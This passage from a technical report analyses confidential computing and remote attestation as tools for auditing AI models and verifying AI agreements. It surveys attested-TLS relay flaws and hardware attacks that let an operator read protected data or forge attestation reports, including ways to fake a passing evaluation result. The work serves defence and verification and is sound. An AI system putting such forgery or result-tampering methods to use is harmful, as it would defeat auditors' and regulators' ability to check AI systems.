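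The auditors also found that Meta's measurement did not cover the ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware the machine has. The hypervisor supplies these tables, so a malicious one could have described a fake device. While booting, the virtual machine would have given that device permission to read and write any part of memory, and the attacker could then have taken messages or keys from protected memory. Meta wrote a custom bootloader that verifies the tables, so tampering now changes the measurement.

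Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly. It deliberately left the other eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits thinks negative testing would have caught many of the issues. In a negative test, the developer supplies malicious or broken input and confirms that the system rejects it. Ordinary tests miss these faults because an honest server passes even an incomplete check.

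### From the first boot program to the model

Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2025) describe remote attestation in public clouds as a way to verify a workload's initial state. The first program therefore has to extend the evidence to whatever loads later, including the model's weights. In Meta's system, this works as follows:

1. AMD's security processor hashes the firmware, the Linux kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small temporary file system that contains the first boot program.
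2. The temporary file system includes the hash of the main file system. The boot program compares the two before going on.
3. The main file system contains a package loader. It compares each later package with an expected hash and with a signed proof that the hash appears in the outside log.
4. An attestation agent collects these proofs and has the processor sign a hash of the whole collection in every report.

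The launch measurement alone fixes the main file system, because a different file system would need a different hash in step 2, which would change what the hardware measures in step 1. Models and prompts change on a separate schedule, so Meta reports them separately in step 4 and can update a model without changing the launch measurement. Other systems get the same flexibility from Intel's running registers or, like the journal app's servers, from a virtual TPM.

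A phone only has to check that every component is on the approved list, but the auditor has to know which approved model answered. The report must therefore identify the model, not just confirm that Meta logged it.

Even a complete chain shows only what the machine loaded, not what happened afterwards. If a specially written prompt exploits a bug and takes over the serving program, a second attestation would not reveal the takeover, because the hardware would report the same launch measurement again. The measured software has to prevent such takeovers itself, for instance by refusing to run any file it has not checked.

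### From a hash to code that somebody has read

Nobody can tell from a measurement what the program does. With a **reproducible build**, anyone who compiles the published source with the same tools gets an identical file and can compute the measurement from it. Most software does not build reproducibly by default, because compilers tend to insert dates, folder names and other details of the machine they run on. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress but full reproducibility is still difficult.

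As a substitute, a **trusted builder** compiles the source and signs a statement that a certain version of the code produced a certain hash. Meta has added automated build pipelines that verify where each file came from. This helps against a rogue engineer but does less for a user who distrusts Meta as a whole. For that user, somebody else should run the builder, or the builder should run in a TEE and attest to its own work.

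A **transparency log** is meant to make the company commit to one public list, so that a special version for a single victim leaves a trace. It does not show that the software is safe. Many logs use a Merkle tree, in which the log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one value remains. Changing any entry changes that final value, and proving that one entry is among a million takes only about 20 hashes. Meta notes that the log Cloudflare maintains for it is a simpler list with timestamps, numbering and Cloudflare's signatures, not a Merkle tree. Users therefore depend more on Cloudflare's honesty.

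Outsiders may also have to wait to examine a new release. If it contains a security fix that other companies have not yet published, Meta may withhold the files, typically for up to 90 days. Meanwhile, phones accept the release because its hash is in the log. A researcher who finds a leak three months later cannot help the people who have already used the service, although an auditor who finds a flaw that late can still reject a test result.

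An AI company may be unwilling to publish its inference software at all. It can still have the software reviewed:

1. The company shows an outside auditor the source code under a confidentiality agreement.
2. The auditor compiles the code, or has a builder that both sides trust compile it, and computes the measurement.
3. The auditor signs a statement that names the measurement and describes what the review covered.
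4. The company puts the statement in a transparency log, and verifiers look for the measurement there.

Verifiers now depend on the auditor's skill and honesty, and may want statements from more than one auditor. The review must also keep up with releases. Meta updates its base image every week, and no auditor will reread an entire operating system that often. But Meta logs each component separately, so reviewers can concentrate on what changed. According to Meta's *WhatsApp Private Processing*, researchers can also query the live service and check the build hash of the TEEs it is running.

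### A valid report on the wrong connection

TLS is the protocol that protects ordinary web connections. In an opening exchange called the handshake, the server proves its identity with a certificate and the two sides agree on fresh encryption keys. Attested TLS adds a TEE's report. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) put the report inside the server's certificate, so existing TLS software didn't have to change. Its design, RA-TLS, became popular, and Meta uses a version of it.

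A group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden published two analyses of such protocols in 2026. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network.

The first analysis, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), models Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard. Both use the attestation in place of the usual certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore redirect the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE, which is called **diversion**. One compromised TEE anywhere would endanger every connection that uses the protocol.

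In a **relay**, the client connects to the attacker, who presents a report from a genuine TEE elsewhere. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examines protocols that send the report during the handshake. It starts from a model in which diversion is already fixed and tests seven values the TEE could include in its report to tie the report to the connection.

| Value in the signed report | Where it was in use |
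|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | |
| Server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, an industry proof of concept, Meta's updated design |
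| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early version of the draft standard |

All seven failed. A nonce alone does not stop the attack, because the attacker can forward it to the real TEE. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. With that key, the attacker can complete a handshake with the client and present the TEE's genuine report.

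The property they wanted was that, for any report *ev* and any keys *x* and *y*,

client accepts *ev* with key *x*, and server issued *ev* with key *y* → *x* = *y*

Sardar and colleagues tested it for three keys: the first secret that the two sides agree on, the key that protects the rest of the handshake, and the key that protects the user's data. The last key matters most for a private prompt, but it depends on handshake messages that the server sends after the report, so a report sent during the handshake cannot include anything derived from it. They recommend attesting after the handshake, when both sides can derive a value from the finished session and the TEE can sign it.

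The public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, names only Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation in TEEs. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* lists the severity as 7.5 out of 10, a rating that assumes local access and a difficult attack. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, writing for Cocos AI in *TLS and TEEs*, admit that its reports had no cryptographic link to the TLS session. They add that an attacker must first extract a private key from the TEE, and that Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection.

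Cocos AI changed the design in version 0.9.0. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, give the new value as

Hash(public key ‖ exporter(label, nonce))

where the exporter is a function that derives a value from the secrets of the current TLS session. A stolen signing key no longer lets an attacker move the report to another session.

Others responded over the summer. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, record that the industry group archived its proof of concept in July and that the draft's authors withdrew the draft a day later. Edgeless Systems also published an advisory in July. In September, Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable that month. Meta's guide of October 2026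 still describes a report that covers a nonce and the server's public key.

One of the further mistakes that came to light in August was that Cocos AI's software could accept an AMD report with an empty data field. A binding value gives no protection, however it is chosen, if the verifier accepts reports without it.

Sardar and colleagues compare the 7.5 score with lower scores for attacks on TEE hardware, such as 5.3 for BadRAM, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an attacker might well need a hardware attack to steal the private key. But the attacker could also get the key if the company created it outside the TEE or if it is predictable. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw that made some AMD processors return poor random numbers while reporting success, though they do not claim that it broke any of these products.

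Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, correctly argues that the fault lies in the protocol, not the hardware. Van Lare's company, Anjuna, sells an alternative in which each TEE must pass attestation to receive a shared secret, which it then uses to open the connection. This stops diversion only if the service that hands out the secret also checks which machine is requesting it. Van Lare says diversion is impossible because an impostor could not attest, but the impostor may be a genuine TEE running the right software on a compromised machine, and it would pass attestation.

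*TEE Anchor* (2026) addresses this question of ownership by proposing that the machine prove it belongs to a trustworthy organisation where physical attacks are not feasible. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the ordinary certificate check and also attests to the temporary key that the server contributes to the current session. The system holds back the client's data until the attestation check succeeds. An attacker who steals only the long-term certificate key therefore cannot pass both checks, as they could in designs that use the same key for both.

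A successful relay defeats secrecy completely. The user's device verifies a genuine TEE but then encrypts the prompt for the attacker, who can forward it to the real service and return a normal answer, so the user notices nothing wrong.

If the TEE signs the hashes of the model, the input and the result together, relaying the report does not weaken the proof. But if the TEE attests once and then sends its results over the connection, a relay attacker can change a failing result to a passing one. If an attacker diverts the auditor to another machine, the auditor gets a correct result but doesn't know which machine produced it. That result is enough to support "this model scores 90%" but not "the servers that answer users run this model", which may also require proof of the machine's location.

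### Checking months later, and convincing others

The user's phone has to convince only itself. An auditor may open the report a year later and then have to persuade a regulator who took no part in the test. The phone can fetch current certificates and revocation lists, but the auditor needs the old ones, and a vendor or cloud provider may no longer supply them. The auditor should therefore archive:

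- the report with its full certificate chain
- the revocation lists and minimum firmware versions of that day
- the nonce, and evidence of when the auditor chose it
- the source code and build tools, or the signed statement from whoever reviewed them
- the model, inputs and results, or at least their hashes and the name of whoever holds the originals

Certificates also expire (within hours, for AWS Nitro Enclaves), so an ordinary check a year later would reject the report. The auditor has to check whether the certificate was valid when the TEE signed the report, so the evidence must include the date of signing.

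**Trusted time.** The operator usually controls the machine's clock and could turn it back to make an old program or certificate look current. Meta's virtual machines get an authenticated time over the network when they boot, then count forward from it with an AMD counter that the hypervisor cannot influence. If the phone also sends a time, the service uses the later of the two.

An auditor can also use outside sources to establish when the TEE signed the report. If the nonce is an unpredictable random number from a public source, the TEE must have signed after the number was published. If an independent log then records the report's hash, the signature must predate that entry. A random number that the auditor chose privately is less convincing to others, because the auditor could have given it to the company in advance.

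**Rollback.** Many TEEs have no permanent storage, so they keep encrypted files on the operator's disk. The operator cannot read or edit these files but can replace them with older copies. If a test program stores its count of failed attempts this way, the operator can restore yesterday's file and erase the failures since then. The program can prevent this by sending each record to an outside log, with a number and the hash of the previous record, before it continues. If the operator then restored an older file, the program's next record would reuse a number already in the log, revealing the rollback.

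A host can use the same trick with revocation lists, since an old list does not include newly revoked software. Meta publishes a list every three hours, and each signature on a list expires after 24 hours, so a host that withholds new lists can keep getting revoked software accepted for a day at most. For an auditor, having a dated copy of every list matters more than expiry.

**Reports signed before a compromise.** When an attestation key leaks, a user's phone can stop accepting reports signed with it, but an auditor may already have hundreds of such reports, most of them probably genuine. A sensible rule is to accept a report only if an independent log recorded it before the earliest date an attacker could plausibly have had the key.

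That earliest date is hard to determine. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed in *DDRop* that an attacker could forge attestation reports on Intel TDX using a small device on the memory bus. They had told Intel and AMD earlier, and somebody else may have found the method before that. So the cut-off should fall well before the announcement, particularly for machines that the prover could open. Reports after the cut-off need other support, such as repeating the test on different hardware. The parties should agree on the rule before the audit starts, because afterwards each will prefer the date that suits its case.

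Attestation signatures do not appear to have moved to post-quantum schemes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. SEV-SNP and TDX sign their reports with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method whose signatures a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge. Meta's October 2026 guide also specifies an elliptic-curve key for the certificate that carries the report.

For secrecy, replacing the key-agreement method is more urgent than replacing the signature, because someone could record encrypted traffic today and attack the key agreement later. The signature matters more for archived proofs. A dated log entry protects these proofs only if the log does not rely on signatures that could later be forged. An auditor can renew the protection by hashing the whole archive and having an independent service timestamp the hash with a post-quantum signature while the old signatures are still secure.

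## What hardware attacks do to secrecy and to proof

Even when an attestation passes every check, the verifier assumes that the chip kept its attestation key secret and ran the program as loaded. Researchers have broken both assumptions on machines that an ordinary verifier would have accepted. Some attacks let the operator read protected data. Others change what a program does or what the hardware reports about it, and a few give the attacker a key for signing false reports about any program.

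The attacks also differ in the access they need. Some need only control of the host's software, including the hypervisor. Every operator has that control, so any operator could carry them out. Other attacks require someone to attach a device to the machine.

### Reading protected data

Memory encryption hides the contents of memory but not the addresses a program accesses. If a medical program looks up a diagnosis in a table where each diagnosis has its own address, anyone who sees which address the program reads can work out the diagnosis. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes how someone with physical access can record these addresses using a device placed between the processor and the memory.

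Operators can often learn similar patterns through software, by timing shared parts of the processor or watching which memory pages a program requests. The usual defence is to write code whose steps and memory addresses don't depend on any secret, as van Schaik, Seto and colleagues explain in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on Intel SGX. Programmers write encryption routines this way, but it is much harder to do for a large general-purpose program.

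Some flaws expose data directly, whatever the programmer does. In November 2026, a team from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that requires only control of the hypervisor. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that when a virtual machine fails to start, the processor leaves part of its saved state in a cache, where the hypervisor can recover it. The team obtained a disk-encryption key from a test machine whose kernel they had changed to pause while the key was exposed. They say a real attacker could instead step through the program until the key appeared.

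This kind of attack defeats the purpose of the TEE for a user with a private prompt, because the operator can read the prompt even though the attestation remains accurate.

The auditor may lose nothing from a leaky TEE when the company tests its own model on its own machine. The TEE then amounts to the transparent enclave described earlier, and its proof holds as long as the attestation key stays secret. *SKYFALL* reports recovering virtual machine state, decrypted microcode (the processor's own low-level code) and protected firmware memory. It does not list AMD's attestation key, which a separate security processor on the chip handles.

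A reading attack does harm the auditor if the test questions must stay secret or if the program authenticates its results with a session key. A session key is as vulnerable to Skyfall as the disk key was.

### Changing what a program does

Suppose the auditor's test program counts unsafe answers and reports a pass if the count is zero at the end. If the operator can make the machine lose every update to the count, a model that gave 50 unsafe answers will pass. The attestation will correctly identify the program, model and questions, but the result will be false. A transparent enclave does not prevent this, because its design assumes that the operator can observe the computation but not alter it.

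CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD processors, caused this kind of loss through software alone. A processor keeps recent changes in a fast cache before it copies them to main memory. CacheWarp let a malicious hypervisor discard those changes, so the virtual machine kept running with older values. Researchers used this to log in to a protected virtual machine without the password. The attack broke SEV-SNP's guarantee against outdated data until AMD updated its microcode.

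*StackWarp*, a newer software attack by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, alters the stack pointer, a register that holds the location of a program's current working data. With the wrong value, the program may use the wrong data or continue at the wrong instruction.

BadRAM, by De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), describes an attack that exploits memory modules. Each module has a small chip that gives the processor information about how the module is organised. By changing that information, an attacker can make two addresses lead to the same physical memory, which is called aliasing. The attacker can then use one address to reach data that the processor protects at the other. The attacker still sees only encrypted bytes but can save them and put them back later. CyberInsider reports that BadRAM could also bypass SEV-SNP's attestation. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory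 configuration when the machine starts.

That check doesn't help if the aliasing begins later. Battering RAM (2025) used a device that cost under $50 and behaved normally until after start-up, according to Keysight (2025). It let the attacker read and change SGX memory in plaintext and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw.

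Attacks that alter a program threaten the user as well as the auditor. An operator who can log in without a password can read everything in the virtual machine, and a program working with old values may skip the check meant to keep data inside.

### Genuine signatures on false measurements

An attacker who can make the hardware sign the wrong measurement does not need the attestation key. The attacker puts the expected value in the report, so the verifier's comparison succeeds, and the signature and certificates are genuine.

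*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) did this to SEV-SNP without physical access. When an AMD server starts, its security processor fills in the table of page owners. The motherboard's start-up firmware helps decide where those writes go. AMD does not trust this firmware, so the security processor checks its settings. The check missed a way to misdirect the writes, so part of the table never took effect. The researchers could then forge attestation reports and switch on debugging for a running virtual machine.

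AMD fixed that flaw, but an ETH Zurich team that included some of the same researchers found a different way to get a similar result. *Mior* (2026) calls its attack software-only, although the attacker must control the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and a device in the machine, such as a graphics card. The Hacker News reports that reading and changing a virtual machine's memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the team gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one.

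The researchers tested Mior on one AMD Zen 5 processor, the current generation, and consider the two previous generations potentially affected. The attack worked even with ciphertext hiding, an optional AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August 2026 and planned to give server makers the full platform update in December. An auditor should require the fixed firmware version in reports from these machines and be wary of older reports if the company controlled the machine.

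DDRop, the report-forging attack discussed earlier, shows how a defence can help one user of a TEE more than another. The attack uses a device built from $159 of parts to make the memory silently ignore selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if they were current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first active attack of this kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Someone needs brief physical access to the machine to install the device, after which the attack runs from software.

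De Meulemeester and colleagues obtained two results on Intel TDX that matter here:

- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its readable memory. They then restored the original data, so its attestation status did not change. They showed this only in TDX's default integrity mode.
- They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted program. This also worked in Intel's stronger mode, which adds a cryptographic checksum to memory.

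The stronger mode gives each virtual machine its own encryption key, which stops one virtual machine from tampering with another. This protects a customer whose program already runs on the server. It protects an auditor much less, because the company being audited may start a false virtual machine and forge its measurement, which does not require tampering with any other machine. New users are also at risk if their software accepts the forged measurement and sends their prompts to the false virtual machine.

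### From reading memory to forging reports

*SGAxe* (van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attack that reads secret data can also let an attacker forge proof. The researchers used CacheOut, a software attack that could recover data from SGX enclaves even while they were idle. Intel's Quoting Enclave, which holds the attestation key, was as vulnerable as any other. The researchers first obtained the key that protected its stored data, then used it to recover the attestation key. With that key, an unprotected program could pass as a genuine enclave.

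A privacy feature of Intel's attestation scheme at the time meant the damage could spread unusually far. The scheme let a chip sign as a member of a large group without identifying itself. In its fully anonymous mode, an attacker with a single stolen key could produce signatures that might have come from any of millions of processors. Intel did not recommend this mode by default, and in the other mode a verifier could at least recognise repeated signatures from the same chip.

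The researchers told Intel about CacheOut in October 2019, and Intel scheduled the microcode update for June 2020. Computer makers then have to distribute such updates. In their survey, van Schaik and colleagues found that manufacturers took about 52 days after a flaw became public to provide updates for half of their products. The video player PowerDVD accepted outdated machines rather than lock out its customers. An auditor can usually be stricter and postpone a test until the company has updated the machine.

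An update may not restore trust if the attacker has the secret from which a chip derives all its signing keys. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how AMD gives each firmware version its own key. In simplified form, the rule is

seed for version v = Hash(seed for version v + 1)

with the chip's secret root seed at version 255. Firmware at version 10 can compute the seed for version 9 by hashing its own once more. It cannot compute the seed for version 11, because nobody can run the hash backwards. But anyone who has the root seed can compute all of them.

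Shen and Qin extracted that seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed control of the host and the ability to replace its stored firmware, but no physical access. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that fixed the flaws they used, so insisting on the latest firmware does not protect a verifier from such forgeries. Each seed belongs to one chip, but anyone who controls a Milan server could try to obtain its seed, so an auditor has good reason to refuse reports from that whole generation.

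### TEE.fail

Until recently, many people who relied on TEEs thought only a well-funded laboratory could attack the memory wires. Earlier work estimated that the equipment cost about $170,000. In September 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack on SGX machines with the older DDR4 memory. It used less than $1,000 of hardware and obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by a practitioner at the blockchain company Ritual.

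TEE.fail followed in October and extended the method to DDR5, and so to Intel TDX. Chuang, Seto and colleagues presented *TEE.fail* at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They again spent under $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. According to the Ritual review, the attack takes about 15 minutes. The attacker must also control the host's software to decide when the protected program runs and where its data go in memory.

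The device only records encrypted data as it moves between the processor and memory, and cannot decrypt it. But the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, so an attacker can recognise repetitions. The researchers recorded Intel's software producing a single signature and found enough repetitions to work out the signing key.

They took a key one step above the ordinary attestation key. Intel certifies a **provisioning certification key** for each machine, and a small Intel program uses that key to certify the machine's attestation key. The chain is

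Intel's root key → certification key → attestation key → report

Anyone with the certification key can create a new attestation key, certify it, and use it to sign a report with any contents. They can do this on any computer, even one without a TEE or an Intel processor. SGX and TDX use the same certification key, so the researchers could forge reports for both.

The machine whose key was extracted had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest level of trust, meaning it had every available security update. According to the Ritual review, the researchers also produced a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at this level. A user or auditor who checked the certificate chain and the update status would have found nothing wrong.

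**AI workloads.** The researchers then tried the false reports on software that hosts AI programs. NVIDIA's GPUs sign their own attestation, but a verifier relies on the CPU's report to know that the GPU is attached to a protected virtual machine. The researchers took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, with a forged Intel report in place of the CPU's. With this evidence, two applications, a tool for running code notebooks and a web interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA attestation while their work ran without TEE protection.

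Chuang and colleagues did not need to steal a key from NVIDIA for their attack. The attack would let an unprotected server read every prompt a user sends, and it could give an auditor a report naming an approved test program that never ran. A more secure GPU cannot prevent this on its own if the verifier relies on a forged report about the system around the GPU.

They also attacked a non-production instance of BuilderNet, a system that arranges transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest operator could use the attack to extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

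On AMD's newest processors, researchers recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even though ciphertext hiding was on and the program was written to resist timing attacks. The key was the program's own, not AMD's attestation key. This result therefore defeats secrecy and any proof that depends on the program's key, but it does not let the attacker sign attestations as AMD's hardware.

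### Why server memory allows these attacks

Intel's original SGX for personal computers had stronger memory protection, but it covered little memory. Chuang and colleagues trace the server versions' weakness to the increase in protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The server versions omit two protections in order to cover that much memory at an acceptable speed.

The first is encryption that produces different bytes each time the same data is written. Server TEEs instead use deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same bytes, and TEE.fail exploits this repetition. If a program stores "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer who once learns which bytes mean "yes" can recognise every later "yes" there without the encryption key.

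The second is freshness, the protection against replayed data. BadRAM and DDRop depend on its absence. (CacheWarp also made a program use old values, but inside the processor, so stronger memory encryption alone would not have stopped it.)

Ensuring freshness takes a lot of extra work because the processor needs a version number for each piece of memory and has to protect the version numbers too. If each piece is 64 bytes, 512 megabytes contain about 8.4 million pieces and 1 terabyte contains about 17 billion. The processor can't keep 17 billion version numbers on the chip, but it can store them in ordinary memory under a tree of checksums and keep only the top of the tree on the chip. With eight entries under each checksum, the tree needs 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for 1 terabyte, and an ordinary read or write may involve several levels.

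To protect memory with less overhead, *SecDDR* (2022) proposes that the processor and each memory module agree on a secret key and use it to authenticate the traffic between them. This needs new memory modules with their own keys and certificates, so it cannot protect existing servers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of current processors through a microcode update.

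### How far one break spreads

In the earlier example of one broken server among 1,000, random assignment limits a reading attack to about one request in a thousand. It does not protect the company's weights, because every machine holds a copy and an attacker can steal the whole model by reading them from one machine. The same is true of any secret that all the machines share.

The Secret network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its programs' data private, had this problem several times. All its machines shared a master secret. In the earlier SGX survey, van Schaik and colleagues registered one vulnerable server and extracted the 32-byte secret, which let them decrypt the private state of every program on the network. They tested this only on their own transactions. The WireTap researchers later joined the test network with a forged attestation and received its secret. For TEE.fail, Chuang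 and colleagues took a private key directly from Secret's enclave and used it to get the master key. This didn't require a forged attestation, so protecting Intel's signing programs alone would not have prevented it.

An attacker who steals a certification key can sign reports that supposedly come from machines the attacker has never touched, or from machines that don't exist. If the verifier accepts any certified Intel chip, one stolen key is enough to produce 1,000 reports. Honest companies also cannot show from the report alone that theirs is genuine.

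A verifier can limit the damage by checking which chip signed each report. The Ritual review points out that each report of Intel's current type carries an identifier for the processor. If 1,000 reports from supposedly separate machines all carry the same identifier, something is wrong. To avoid this check, an outside attacker would have to steal more keys. A company that owns the machines could take a key from each one. At 15 minutes per machine, 1,000 machines would take 250 hours, or roughly six weeks for one technician.

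This weakens the earlier argument that proof is easier to protect than secrecy. Most leaks leave proof intact, because the attestation key is a much smaller target than all of a machine's data. But a leaked key can do wider damage than one machine's leaked prompts.

### The vendors' position on physical attacks

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks such as TEE.fail out of scope, meaning their products are not designed to stop them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notice says the research does not change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. AMD took a similar position on attackers with access to the motherboard in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

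In an earlier notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) says that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data, and that it documented this in 2021. It recommends its stronger integrity mode as additional protection against aliasing. However, that mode exists only on processors newer than the third-generation Xeons that Battering RAM targeted, and its checksums do not stop a device that only reads memory traffic.

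The exclusion does not cover every attack described here. CacheWarp, StackWarp, Skyfall and Fabricked need no physical access, and Mior says that it stays within AMD's published threat model. A verifier can expect fixes for such flaws and should insist on them.

How much the exclusion matters depends on who controls the building. It matters less at a large cloud provider if the user and the company mainly fear hackers or a careless administrator, because the provider's guards and access controls make a physical attack difficult. The Ritual review quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who thinks it is a mistake to try to eliminate all trust in the host. Glaze sees the technology as useful because it makes forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. That is a reasonable defence of renting a TEE from a provider with a reputation to lose.

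That answer is weaker for a user who wants secrecy from the provider itself, which companies often describe as the technology's purpose. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and government-compelled access among the ways to get a device into a server. A company that installs its model on a customer's premises is in an even worse position, because the customer has the machine and may have good reason to want the weights.

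For proof, the chip vendor's security promise may exclude the attacker the auditor is worried about. A company that owns the machine has unlimited physical access, qualified staff and a motive to report a passing score. It also employs the guards, and a cost of $1,000 is trivial for a company that buys AI servers. The auditor cannot cite the vendor's promise as protection against this company.

The exclusion is easier to accept if the company rents the machine from a cloud provider that has no interest in the result. The auditor then relies on the provider to keep the company away from the hardware. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. This advice also applies to auditors, but they need evidence that the report came from that provider's cloud as well.

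### The attacks compared

The table describes each attack as its discoverers demonstrated it. An attack that produces only a false report still puts users' secrets at risk if their software relies on that report before sending data.

| Attack | Access needed | Effect on secrecy | Effect on proof | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | Exposes a virtual machine's data | None, if the attestation key and any session key stay secret | AMD microcode and platform firmware |
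| CacheWarp (2023) and StackWarp (2026) | Hypervisor | An altered program can expose data | An altered program can give a false result | AMD microcode |
| BadRAM (2025) | Host software and the memory modules' configuration chips | Fails on the affected machine | Fails, because the attacker can bypass attestation | AMD firmware that checks memory at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Host software and a $50 device on DDR4 memory | Exposes SGX memory | Fails through altered SGX memory or false SEV-SNP attestation | No software fix; physical protection |
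| Fabricked and Mior (2026) | Hypervisor and start-up firmware; for Mior, also a device such as a graphics card | Exposes a virtual machine's memory | Fails, because the hardware signs a false measurement | AMD firmware, with the fixed version required by the verifier |
| DDRop (2026) | Host software and a $159 device on DDR5 memory | Exposes other TDX virtual machines in the default mode | Fails on TDX, even in the stronger mode | Stronger mode for secrecy; physical protection for both uses |
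| SGAxe (2020) | Host software | Exposes enclave data | Fails, because a stolen key can sign false SGX reports | Intel microcode and rejection of outdated machines |
| Root seed theft on EPYC Milan (2026) | Host software and stored firmware | Users may trust a false report and send data to an unprotected machine | Fails for every firmware version on that chip | Refusal of reports from this processor generation |
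| WireTap and TEE.fail (2025) | Host software and a device costing under $1,000 | Exposes keys and other secrets in memory | Fails, because a stolen Intel key can sign reports for any computer | No microcode fix; physical protection and checks on which machine signed |

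## When the party being checked owns the machines

Physical protection is the only remedy for several of these attacks. A cloud customer who fears a curious administrator can rely on the provider for that protection, but an auditor cannot rely on the company under audit. If the AI company in the running case uses its own data centre, its engineers could spend a year probing the memory bus.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chip security has mostly protected users from other people, but that here the users may be the attackers. It distinguishes attackers who spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and don't care who finds out. A company that a regulator can fine or prosecute will usually want to stay hidden, while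 a state ready to leave a treaty may not care.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, plan for states that are determined to conceal violations. According to Gloria Z, such a state might have access to the data centre before any inspector arrives, influence over the chip vendors, and a large intelligence service. The verifier then needs evidence for things that a cloud customer usually takes on trust:

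| Question | What a cloud customer relies on | What a regulator or treaty partner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone opened the machine? | The provider's guards | Seals, inspections, or hardware that reacts to tampering |
| Which chip signed the report? | Any genuine chip will do | A named chip on a list that the owner cannot change alone |
| Where is the chip? | A contract with the provider | Evidence of its location or of who has custody of it |
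| Did the vendor certify only real chips? | The vendor's reputation | A check that does not depend on one vendor |

### Authentic results before secrecy

For monitoring AI development, O'Gara and colleagues make authentic results the primary requirement and treat confidentiality as a further concern. Baker and colleagues require even less of the hardware. The chip needs secure boot, which lets it run only approved system software, and this must be at least tamper-evident so that nobody can disable it unnoticed. Ideally, the chip also holds a signing key that the owner cannot read or overwrite without leaving traces. Baker and colleagues consider confidential computing and full tamper-proofing helpful but not necessary.

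The vendor usually decides which software secure boot accepts. If the verifier distrusts the vendor, it may be possible to revoke the vendor's key and let the verifier approve software instead. Owners can often turn secure boot off, which would count as tampering here. A firmware update might remove that option, or a counter in the chip could record each time the chip ran without approved firmware.

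O'Gara and colleagues want each chip to generate its own signing key, so that no copy exists outside it. A registry would record each chip's public key and owner. They also suggest that a small, separate security module might be enough for some purposes, without a full TEE. Such a module is easier to defend, but it signs whatever it receives, so a false reading from elsewhere on the chip would still get a valid signature.

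Secrecy still matters, because no company will accept a scheme that exposes its weights to a rival state's inspectors. Hidden test questions are harder to protect on the owner's hardware. Baker and colleagues describe a separate "trusted cluster" that could run tests with hidden questions. The verifier protects the result by supplying and guarding the chips. To protect the weights, the prover controls what leaves the building.

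### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the means to alter it, and tamper-resistant if only some attackers do. An attack on tamper-evident hardware may succeed, but an inspector can notice it quickly and cheaply. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for instance by deleting its keys when someone opens the case.

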